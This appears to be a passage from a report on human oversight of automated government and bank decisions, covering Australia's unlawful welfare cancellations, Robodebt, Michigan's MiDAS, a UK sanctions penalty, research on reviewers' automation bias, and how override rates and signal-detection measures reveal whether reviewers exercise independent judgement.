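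Officials did exercise judgement about excuses. Between April 2022 and July 2024 they investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone, and rejected 27% of them after talking to the job seeker, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Common reasons were illness and confusion about what the job seeker had to do. Officials controlled the finding that led to a cancellation, but nobody controlled the cancellation itself, so an auditor who saw only this override rate could easily have concluded, mistakenly, that people controlled the system.

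Officials often had little information even when deciding whether to accept an excuse. Providers' records were brief and generic, and in the cases that the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined, the outcome depended most on how well job seekers could explain their lives to a stranger. In a related kind of review, Services Australia found that 51% of the people it assessed between July and September 2024 could not meet the requirements that their providers had set. The reason was usually something that the job seeker had only just disclosed, so software that relied on the providers' reports would have missed it.

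The 985 automatic cancellations affected 964 people, some more than once. (The figure of 9,642 in some accounts comes from misreading a footnote mark after "964" as another digit.) Another 45 people lost their payments automatically under a different provision, after DEWR should have stopped such cancellations. Each cancellation cost the job seeker at least four weeks' income. The usual payment was between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, well below an estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult. Of the 964 people, about a quarter had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness, and 46% were First Nations people, who made up about 16% of those using the employment service.

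DEWR's later review suggests that most of these payments would have continued if officials had applied the 2022 amendment. The department decided to compensate only people whose payments would have continued if an official had exercised the discretion lawfully. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, or roughly two for every three people affected. That proportion is only a rough guide, because staff reviewing a case years later may be more or less generous than an official would have been at the time.

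### Checks that used the wrong yardstick

DEWR had prepared the amendment believing it would only bring the law into line with existing practice. Its policy team assumed its lawyers knew how much of the process the software handled, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording required. In April 2021 Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said that it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it expected no changes to policies or processes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia pursued the issue further.

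The agencies' quality checks rested on the same misunderstanding. DEWR tested whether its code followed its business rules, which nobody had updated. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions that the law did not support, but assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful. Routine checks did find other faults. In February 2024, DEWR discovered that fixing two earlier errors had created a third, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people.

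DEWR learned of the unlawful cancellations from outside lawyers, who raised the problem in September 2023, seventeen months after the law changed, while advising it on something else. DEWR waited almost six weeks before formally asking for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, nearly ten months after the first warning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered that the draft advice gave DEWR enough reason to stop well before July, and that by continuing it passed the risk to job seekers. DEWR could have switched the cancellations off at any time, but that power did not protect job seekers while the department waited to be more certain.

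DEWR did not announce the pause when it began and did not brief the Ombudsman until late November. In February 2025, Services Australia was still writing to job seekers to warn that their next failure could end their payments.

### Compensation and a partial restart

DEWR also hired Deloitte to compare its IT system with the law and policy behind it. Deloitte finished the review in June 2025. It could give no assurance about the integrity or appropriateness of the system's decisions, and found that the system's logic was not aligned with the legislation. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) acknowledged that the review did not cover Services Australia's systems or human decision-making, so it provides little evidence about the officials who used the software.

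Deloitte had to replace its review report in September 2025 because some footnotes and references were wrong. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The main finding about the cancellations does not depend on those footnotes, since the Ombudsman had reached it through a separate investigation.

By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered the process unfair. People who disagreed with a refusal had to find evidence about events up to three years old, and anyone who had borrowed money to get by had to make a separate claim for that loss. DEWR didn't say in its first letter when the cancellation had happened.

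He also objected to a part of the system that was still running. When a provider reports a failure in the Penalty Zone, the software suspends the payment at once, before an official has spoken to the job seeker. Elsewhere in the framework, people get five business days to respond first. If officials reject 27% of these reports, around 4,900 of the 18,170 suspensions had no good basis. Most of those people presumably got their money back, but they had to argue their case with no income.

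In December 2025 the government announced funding for human decision-makers to consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before reducing or cancelling a payment. Duggan (2026), the department's secretary, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations for persistent failures would stay on hold until these safeguards were in place, which he expected in the first quarter of 2027.

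Two other penalties resumed on 26 October 2026, according to DEWR: suspensions for refusing work, and cancellations for people who don't re-engage with employment services within four weeks of being told to. The second is used much more widely. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) reports in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that the government used it to cancel more than 80,000 payments in a single year before the pause. Economic Justice Australia, one of the groups that joined the protest, estimates that about 310,000 people were illegally denied payments.

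DEWR argues that many of these people suffered no loss. Its *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* says that the department contacted people up to four times before cancelling, and that a large majority of those who did not respond reported having a job three months later. That is relevant to compensation, but it doesn't show that the cancellations were lawful. It also doesn't help the minority who missed four messages because they were ill or had nowhere to live.

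Campaigners say the restored cancellations can happen without human oversight. DEWR's stated conditions for the restart were IT changes, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards, none of which necessarily requires an official to review each cancellation. Parliament also required digital protections for job seekers in the 2022 law that changed "must" to "may", but these were still a draft in October 2026.

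### Robodebt

Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, searched for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. The software compared the fortnightly earnings people had declared with the annual income in their tax records. If the two did not match and the person supplied no other evidence, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from those averages.

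Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose that someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly declaring that she earns nothing. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. The software calculates that her benefit should have been A$450 lower every fortnight and that she owes A$5,850, when she actually owes nothing.

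Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves and could ask an employer for pay records before deciding whether a debt existed. Once the online version of Robodebt began in 2016, the software could raise a debt without anyone examining the evidence. Staff still answered calls and handled disputes, but welfare recipients now had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from years before. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was treating people wrongly, but she had no power to stop it.

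When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while facing demands for repayment.

Journalists and welfare recipients had drawn attention to false debts by early 2017, and that year a tribunal member ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and decisions at that level of the tribunal were not public, so other recipients could not easily rely on them. Appeals corrected individual debts while the software went on producing new ones. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on appeals to correct automated penalties, because an agency can lose case after case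 without changing the rule.

The scheme collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that her debt was unlawful. The government later repaid what it had collected and dropped the remaining debts. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. In July 2023, the Royal Commission concluded that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman). It also blamed poor design and the suppression of concerns, so it did not suggest that adding a reviewer would have been enough. A reviewer who had to apply the averaging rule would have approved the same false debts.

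### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It then sent the claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through online accounts they no longer used. If they failed to answer within ten days, or gave certain answers, the system could automatically find them guilty of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times their value.

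Until August 2015, the agency issued many of these findings without any staff involvement. In other cases, staff took some part before the agency issued the finding and could in principle have prevented it. When the agency later reviewed its work, it reportedly found that about 93% of the fully automatic findings were wrong, compared with about 44% of those in which staff had taken part. These figures became public mainly through the press. "Wrong" here means that the agency found no fraud on review, although some claimants may still have been overpaid.

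The staff's catch rate depends on how many recommendations were wrong before staff saw them, which the two percentages do not show. The cases that went to staff may also have differed from the others, so the percentages do not establish that human involvement cut errors by half.

If 93 of every 100 recommendations were wrong in both groups, and staff never rejected a correct one, then 44% of the remaining findings would be wrong only if staff let through 5.5 of the 93 errors. They would have caught 94% of the errors. If only half of the recommendations that staff received were wrong, the same assumption about correct recommendations would mean that they caught just 21% of the errors. The figures are therefore compatible with both excellent and very poor reviewers. Either way, claimants fared badly, because fraud findings that staff had handled were still wrong almost as often as they were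 right.

The false findings affected tens of thousands of people. The agency took money from their wages and tax refunds, and some went bankrupt. Lawyers for claimants noticed the pattern and sued in federal court in 2015, and the state's auditor general criticised the agency the following year. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings and refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

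### The Bank of Scotland penalty

On 6 February 2023 a person on the UK sanctions list used a British passport to open an account at Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland. The bank's screening software compared the name with the list and raised no alert. OFSI, the UK Treasury office that enforces financial sanctions, describes the differences in its penalty notice, *Imposition of Monetary Penalty*. The passport had one changed letter and one extra letter in the first name, one changed letter in the surname, and no middle name. The changed letters are common alternatives when Russian names are written in English.

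These small differences can greatly change a similarity score. For a listed name of 27 characters that includes a nine-letter middle name, the three spelling differences alone would give a score of 89 under the edit-distance measure described earlier. Leaving out the middle name and a space adds ten edits and reduces the score to 52. Better software might ignore a missing middle name, but it would also flag more innocent customers.

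The bank had a second chance on 7 February, when another program flagged the customer as a possible politically exposed person, someone whose public position calls for extra checks against corruption. That program used a commercial list that contained the passport's exact spelling. Lloyds Banking Group, the bank's parent company, had bought the list but did not use a commercial list for sanctions screening, although this one would have identified the customer.

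A reviewer began work on this alert on 20 February, thirteen days after the software raised it. The reviewer was assigned to assess the customer's political exposure, but a search of news coverage also revealed the sanctions. The reviewer wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had removed the customer from their lists, when only the EU had. The account stayed open. The reviewer could have referred the case to the sanctions team, but the bank's procedures did not explicitly require it, and its sanctions training was out of date.

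The bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39 before it restricted the account on 24 February. Of the £76,000 paid in, £75,000 arrived between 20 and 24 February, so the reviewer's mistake mattered far more than what happened in the two weeks before it. Staff discovered the mistake while investigating a related account, and the bank reported itself to OFSI in March. OFSI set the penalty at £320,000 and halved it because of the voluntary disclosure. It published the case in January 2026.

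The reviewer found the decisive fact without help and then misunderstood it. On OFSI's account, this was not automation bias, because no system had recommended clearing the customer of sanctions. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) concludes that staff need to know when to escalate a case, whom to contact and how. A rule that sent every possible sanctions link to a specialist would have given someone else the chance to notice the mistake.

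### Four ways for control to fail

| What failed | Where | Most direct repair |
|---|---|---|
| The person had no power to decide | Targeted Compliance Framework | A separate decision on the penalty, without which the software cannot cancel |
| There was no person | Robodebt's online system; automatic MiDAS findings | An official who examines the evidence before a debt or finding exists |
| The person did not correct the system | MiDAS findings that involved staff | Better evidence, more time, and tests of whether staff catch errors |
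| The person erred alone | Bank of Scotland | Mandatory escalation and a second check |

The cases do not fit these categories neatly. Services Australia's officials had real power over excuses, and the bank's reviewer worked under poor instructions. It still matters which failure an organisation has, because fixing one may do nothing for another. More time per case would not have helped an official who could only accept an excuse or trigger a cancellation. Giving the bank's reviewer more authority would not have helped either, because the reviewer could already refer the case and saw no reason to.

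Fixing one failure can also expose another. If DEWR gives officials the final say over cancellations in 2027, they will have the power they lacked, but they may still approve nearly every cancellation the system proposes. DEWR can check for this using its own review, which recommended compensation in about two thirds of the earlier cases. If officials cancel almost every payment in similar cases, the department should investigate why.

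Learned models would make some of these failures harder to repair. DEWR could identify all 985 unlawful cancellations because they came from one legal provision and one automatic step. When a model combines hundreds of features, its mistakes may not share a rule that an investigator can search for.

A change in the law would also be harder to carry through in a fitted model than in code. A programmer who knew about the 2022 amendment could have removed the automatic cancellation from the code. A model fitted to decisions from 2018 to 2022 would have learned that a third failure without an excuse always ends in cancellation. Developers could correct that by retraining the model on decisions made under the new law, but in this case it would have learned the same rule again, because no official had ever used the discretion.

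## How reviewers respond to algorithmic recommendations

An official who can refuse a penalty must still notice when the recommendation is wrong. Michigan's figures could not show how often staff noticed, because nobody knew how many of the recommendations were wrong. Researchers avoid this problem by planting errors or, occasionally, by finding a public system that failed in a way they can measure. Most experiments with planted errors have tested students and paid online workers, while the evidence about professionals comes mainly from child protection and the criminal courts.

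### Which errors people catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the US to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

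Workers caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They rejected 82% of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of figures that broke one of the task's rules, such as the rule on which emissions count, even though the rules stayed on the screen. In one table, 79% of workers rejected a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know the two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

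Sanctions work involves both kinds of error. Anyone can see a mistyped date of birth, but a debt calculated under the wrong rule looks correct to an official who doesn't know the rule well. The same staff could therefore seem vigilant or careless depending on which errors the software makes. If reviewers caught errors at the rates in this experiment, they would catch 77% of them in an office where nine in ten were mistyped digits and the rest misapplied rules, and 36% in an office with the opposite mix.

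Some of the workers had completed a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. The sceptics among them caught more wrong figures than those with a favourable view of AI, but also rejected more correct ones. On balance the sceptics were more accurate. Starting with three wrong figures had no clear effect, though Beck and colleagues had expected it to make people warier of the rest.

### Large errors and small corrections

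*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that people intervened least where the recommendation was least accurate. The 2021 experiment had 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland. The task was to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each pupil and a recommendation from a statistical model or another person. Of the participants, 184 could adjust the recommendation and 108 had to accept it.

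People who could adjust the recommendations changed 63% of them and were slightly less accurate than people who had to accept them, missing the pupil's true rank by an average of 18.0 percentile points rather than 17.4. They changed recommendations with large errors (at least 26 points) less often than those with smaller errors (60% versus 64%), and by less when they did (an average of 9.6 points versus 11.3).

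The difference between 64% and 60% is small, and participants had little chance of doing better because they saw the same nine facts as the model. If the model ranked a pupil far too low, the pupil had probably done much better than those facts would suggest, and nothing on the screen showed this. A benefits official who reads only the data that the software used is in a similar position. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reviewers need information that the software lacks than that people are careless.

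Participants who could adjust the recommendations also reported more confidence in their predictions, averaging 48 out of 100, compared with 41 in the other group. A reviewer's sense that she is contributing is therefore poor evidence of her actual contribution.

### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

The main field evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records about the family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

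The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the model had used incorrect inputs and staff had seen incorrect scores. Most scores were close to the right value, but some were far off. Researchers could not ethically have shown staff false scores about real children, so the fault gave them a rare chance to study how professionals respond to such scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen, using 11,802 reports that the law did not require staff to investigate.

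Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but among cases whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They didn't always follow the tool, though. They declined to investigate 34% of all the cases it labelled mandatory and 43% of those it labelled mandatory because of the fault, even though every refusal needed a supervisor's approval.

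Staff did much better with scores that were too low than with scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. After these investigations, the county opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group but only 15% of the others, which suggests that staff had chosen well. When scores were too high, staff behaved much as they did with correct ones, except at the top of the scale.

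These results are limited because a "wrong" score was one that the tool had miscalculated, and a family with a falsely high score may still have needed a visit. Staff may also not have realised that a score was wrong. They had heard the call and could find the missing history in the underlying records, so if they gave that information some weight, they would have departed from faulty scores more often than from accurate ones. But independent judgement requires a reviewer to respond to the facts of the case, which she can do without knowing that the score is wrong.

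The direction of the errors matters more for sanctions, because a falsely high risk score resembles a wrong recommendation to penalise someone, and staff were worse at catching falsely high scores than falsely low ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland courts that found a different pattern when people had made mistakes in preparing sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. One possible explanation is that people look hardest for the mistake they most want to avoid, which for a hotline worker is leaving a child in danger. If so, a bank's reviewer, whose employer pays fines for missed matches, may be quicker to question a cleared alert than a false match.

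The staff had also learned to assess cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after a tool is introduced would do as well, but they cannot answer this with their data.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a later study, measured what happened to the children. It reports a trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. About 170 social workers met in teams of about five to decide which reports to investigate. The sample included 4,681 children, and the researchers randomized whether the team could see the score for each household. In the February 2026 version of the results, children whose scores were available to the teams had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury than children whose scores were hidden, with no change in the overall rate of investigation.

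The teams investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before, so they didn't achieve this by following the score. The score summarised a family's past contact with child protection but left out the new allegation, which the team could see. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score freed workers from searching through old records and let them concentrate on what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams using the score did better than the score would have done alone.

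The trial contained no planted errors, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers catch them. Its effect on the combined measure of harm was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Still, together with the Swiss experiment, the trial suggests that human review is more likely to improve decisions when reviewers have information that the software lacks.

### Following advice that fits a prior view

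A reviewer may also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or an opinion she already holds, which researchers call selective adherence. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes a test of this in the Netherlands, in which people made decisions about teachers' jobs with the help of a prediction. Members of the public were more inclined to follow predictions that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

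When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, they did not find selective adherence. The repeat took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The finding of selective adherence therefore comes from members of the public, and the civil servants' result may not hold when there has been no recent scandal. Neither the public nor the civil servants followed the algorithm more than the human expert.

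Evidence from American courts is less reassuring about professionals. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied recommendations to set lenient bail and found that some decision-makers followed them more often than others. This widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, even though the software gave both groups the same advice.

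### Rejecting good advice

People can also reject a recommendation that would have helped them. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied judges in Virginia, where a risk score was used to recommend alternatives to prison for some offenders. Judges changed their sentencing in response but often departed from the recommendations. Introducing the score did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

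*Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that an offender's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when Virginia's judges would depart from the recommendations. The departures linked to race were towards longer sentences for Black offenders. Some of the others may reflect aims that the score did not include, so they were not necessarily mistakes. The review also reports simulations suggesting that following every recommendation would have shortened sentences but slightly increased reoffending, a trade-off that a judge could reasonably reject.

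Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges in which a minority made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. Both these judges and those who did worse than the algorithm used information beyond its score, but this information helped only the first group. The judges who did better were less likely to release defendants charged with violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

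### Agreement rates in public systems

Officials' agreement with recommendations varies widely between systems.

| System | Reviewer | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| US pretrial risk score, first randomised trial | Judge | 70% |
| Another US pretrial score | Judges | 88% of those to release, under half of those to detain |
| Virginia sentencing score | Judges | 43% of those for an alternative to prison, 73% of those against |
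| Allegheny County's "mandatory" label | Hotline staff | 66% |
| RisCanvi, a reoffending score in Catalonia, Spain | Prison staff | About 97%, according to press reports from 2021 |
| US immigration detention score | Immigration officers | Nearly all of those to detain |

The 70% figure comes from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, which describes a trial of 1,891 cases. Access to the score did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions about who would reoffend. Grimon and Mills note that the trial evaluated only one judge, so the figure may reflect that judge's decisions more than those of American courts in general.

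Responses vary partly because some reviewers are more independent than others. Judges can disregard a score without asking anyone, whereas immigration officers work for the agency that runs the tool and may feel they have little real choice. Rules on rejecting recommendations also differ. Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label, and they might have rejected more labels without that requirement.

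Reviewers' responses also depend on the type of recommendation, as the two figures for Virginia show. A judge who overrides the software to send someone to prison takes a different risk from one who overrides it to keep someone out. In Catalonia, prison staff supply many of the answers that RisCanvi uses to calculate its rating, so when they agree with the rating they are partly agreeing with their own assessment.

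Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied American pretrial officers at work and found that they overrode scores for personal, professional and organisational reasons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the influence of Virginia's score on judges declined over time, whereas growing reliance would have increased it. They conclude that the evidence from courts does not suggest over-reliance. This may not hold for junior officials, who have less freedom to disagree and often far less time.

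### Explanations

Evidence is mixed on whether explaining an algorithm's recommendations makes reviewers less likely to accept them uncritically. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) covers 37 studies of AI tools that help people analyse data. In some, users who were shown evidence against a recommendation felt better informed and spent more time on it. In others, this evidence only added to their mental workload. The studies also disagreed about whether experts show automation bias.

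Ziadeh and Knoche attribute many of these contradictions to poorly described tasks and a lack of testing with the intended users. They also report that experts in a field rely less on explanations of individual recommendations, because they can often decide from the raw data. This suggests that a reviewer with two minutes per alert would do better to read the customer's records than a longer explanation.

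Allegheny's tool gave staff only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought an explanation might have helped staff notice the fault by showing them the false zeros. But they also thought staff might have trusted the explanation and stopped checking the original records, making errors more likely to be missed.

### Workload and the effort of refusing

Beck and colleagues tested what happens when rejecting a recommendation takes more work. Half of their participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. People who had to enter a value rejected fewer of both the wrong and the correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers took participants' characteristics into account.

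This should not reassure an enforcement agency, because accepting a wrong penalty usually does more harm than rejecting a correct one. The result also gives some support to Privacy International's concern that the Home Office tool pushes officials towards accepting its recommendations, because they must give reasons only when they reject one.

Earlier research links automation bias to time pressure and complex tasks, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note, though much of it studied pilots and medical diagnosis. *Computer Says No* (2021), also citing earlier research, reports that reducing people's mental load can lessen the bias. Beck and colleagues found a simple correlation close to zero between time and accuracy, but after adjusting for other differences between workers, they found that those who took longer caught more errors. An office therefore can't assume that reviewers given more time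 will use it to check the right things.

### Accountability and training

*Computer Says No* also reports that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and consider more information. Financial incentives seem to be a poor substitute for accountability. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a 75 pence bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been doing their best. A bonus also would not teach workers a rule they didn't understand.

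There is some evidence that training reduces automation bias, but it is indirect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that participants from the US Military Academy were less prone to this bias than the general public, and suggests that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce the risk. However, people who enter a military academy differ from the public in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training. The paper also finds that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce the opposite tendency to reject good advice. A course that only warns staff about wrong recommendations could therefore make them reject more correct ones, as the sceptics in Beck and colleagues' experiment did.

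### Deciding before seeing the advice

It may be easier to change when a reviewer sees an algorithm's recommendation than to change her attitudes. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report two experiments in which people judged defendants for various crimes, with support from what they believed was an AI system. Incorrect support distorted their judgements, particularly when they saw it before making their own.

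This supports the EDPS's suggestion that auditors consider whether operators would do better to judge a case before seeing the system's recommendation. The experiments were simulations, though, and participants had no queue of real cases to clear. A busy reviewer might enter a quick guess just to see the recommendation and then copy it.

### How far the findings apply to sanctions staff

No published experiment appears to have measured how often people who review sanctions alerts or benefit penalties reject wrong recommendations. Studies of professionals in their own jobs have found that hotline staff can depart from faulty scores, that social workers can combine a score with other information, and that judges often disagree with software, sometimes in ways that disadvantage Black defendants. The findings on extra effort, bonuses and the timing of advice come from people doing tasks set by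 researchers.

Among studies of bank staff, *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) has the setting closest to sanction enforcement. It describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. Three full-time analysts used it for a month on live alerts. The share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to more than 89%, and the analysts said that a language model's written explanations made sorting alerts less mentally demanding. But nobody measured whether they noticed when an explanation was wrong. Participants in the Swiss experiment also felt better about their predictions when they could adjust the advice, but they were slightly less accurate.

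Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, gave three language models a written bank policy and alerts about invented customers, some of whom represented real people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. After he excluded 21 customers whose dates of birth he had generated incorrectly, the models wrongly cleared between 1.6% and 2.2% of the listed people who had triggered an alert. A simple rule that compared dates of birth cleared none of them.

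Reviewers would need different checks to catch the models' mistakes. One model wrongly cleared 24 listed people. In 17 of those cases, it correctly assessed the name and date of birth as compatible with the list entry but cleared the customer anyway. A reviewer who checked only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong. Ordinary software could catch this by comparing the model's assessment with its decision. Another model treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, contrary to the policy. A reviewer would have to know the policy to catch that, and the workers in Beck and colleagues' study missed rule-based errors more often than any other kind.

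Huyut did not test any human reviewers, and two features of bank work make their performance hard to predict. True matches are rare, perhaps one alert in 205 in the earlier example, whereas more than half of the scored figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment were wrong. Someone who sees an error every minute or two has more reason to stay alert than someone who may go days without seeing one. Bank reviewers also seldom learn that they wrongly cleared a customer, so they have little chance to improve with practice.

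Benefits officials are more like the child-welfare staff because they judge conduct from incomplete records and can speak to the people involved. An agency that gives them the original records and time to ask questions has some reason to expect them to catch errors. But Allegheny's staff had the call and the records and still accepted 57% of the wrong labels, so an agency should not assume that its own officials will catch most of the wrong penalties.

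## What case records can show about independent judgement

Published experiments can't show how often an agency's own reviewers catch wrong recommendations, but the agency already has records of their work on real cases. These show whether a reviewer accepted a recommendation, how long she took, which documents she opened, what she wrote and whether anyone later reversed the outcome. The records cost little to analyse. However, most of them show what the reviewer did but not whether she was right.

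### Two offices with the same override rate

The override rate, the share of all recommendations that reviewers reject, is the easiest figure to extract. Suppose two benefits offices each receive 1,000 recommendations to penalise someone, 50 of them wrong. Officials in Office A read the files and reject 40 of the wrong recommendations and 10 of the 950 correct ones. Officials in Office B also reject 5% of recommendations, but at random, which on average means 2.5 wrong ones and 47.5 correct ones.

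| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate (rejections among all 1,000) | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate (rejections among the 50 wrong ones) | 80% | 5% |
| False override rate (rejections among the 950 correct ones) | 1.1% | 5% |
| Wrong outcomes after review | 20 | 95 |

Like the random reviewer described earlier, Office B would do better to accept everything.

If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *H* the catch rate and *F* the false override rate, the override rate is *eH* + (1 − *e*)*F*. The override rate alone can't determine both *H* and *F*, even if *e* is known. For example, if 5% of recommendations are wrong, a 5% override rate is consistent with any catch rate from 0 to 100%.

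The override rate is more informative when it is very low, because the catch rate can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate, *e*. An office that rejects 1% of recommendations when 5% are wrong catches at most a fifth of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write and test software, concludes from a similar comparison that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That conclusion is fair over thousands of cases, but an official who has handled only 20, at an error rate of 5%, has a 36% chance of having seen no wrong recommendations.

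The rate also changes when the software changes. If an update reduced Office A's wrong recommendations from 50 to 10, equally careful officials would reject about 18 recommendations instead of 50, and a manager might suspect that they had stopped reading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Stevenson showing that judges in Kentucky first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. The judges may have learned the tool's faults or returned to old habits, and their agreement rate alone cannot show which.

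A manager who sets a minimum override rate gives staff a reason to reject a few recommendations at random, which would turn Office A into Office B. The Home Office told the ICO that it has no targets for accepting or rejecting its immigration tool's recommendations. This avoids one bad incentive, though a backlog can still encourage staff to accept them.

In 2019 the UK regulator wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to a summary by Data Protection Report. A careful official who often agrees with good software would therefore not be flagged if they could show that they had assessed its output. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and proposes combining such figures with reviews of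 individual cases.

### Ability to spot errors and readiness to intervene

The catch rate also has to be read alongside the false override rate, since an official who rejects every recommendation catches every error. Signal detection theory uses both rates to measure separately how well an official distinguishes wrong recommendations from correct ones and how readily she intervenes. Psychologists developed the theory to study perception and memory, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI.

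The theory assumes that each file gives the reviewer a weaker or stronger impression that something is wrong. Wrong recommendations make a stronger impression on average, but some look fine, and some correct ones look suspicious. She rejects a recommendation when the impression passes her personal threshold. In the simplest version, the impressions from wrong and correct recommendations form two bell curves of the same width, and her sensitivity is the distance between their centres:

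*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so *z*(84%) is roughly 1 and, by symmetry, *z*(16%) is roughly −1.

For Office A, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(1.05%) is −2.31, which gives a *d′* of 3.15. For Office B, both rates are 5%, so *d′* is 0. Office B's rejection of a recommendation is therefore no evidence of whether the recommendation was wrong.

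A second measure, *c* = −½[*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false override rate)], describes the threshold for intervening. A higher value means more reluctance to intervene. Office A has a *c* of 0.73 and Office B has a *c* of 1.64.

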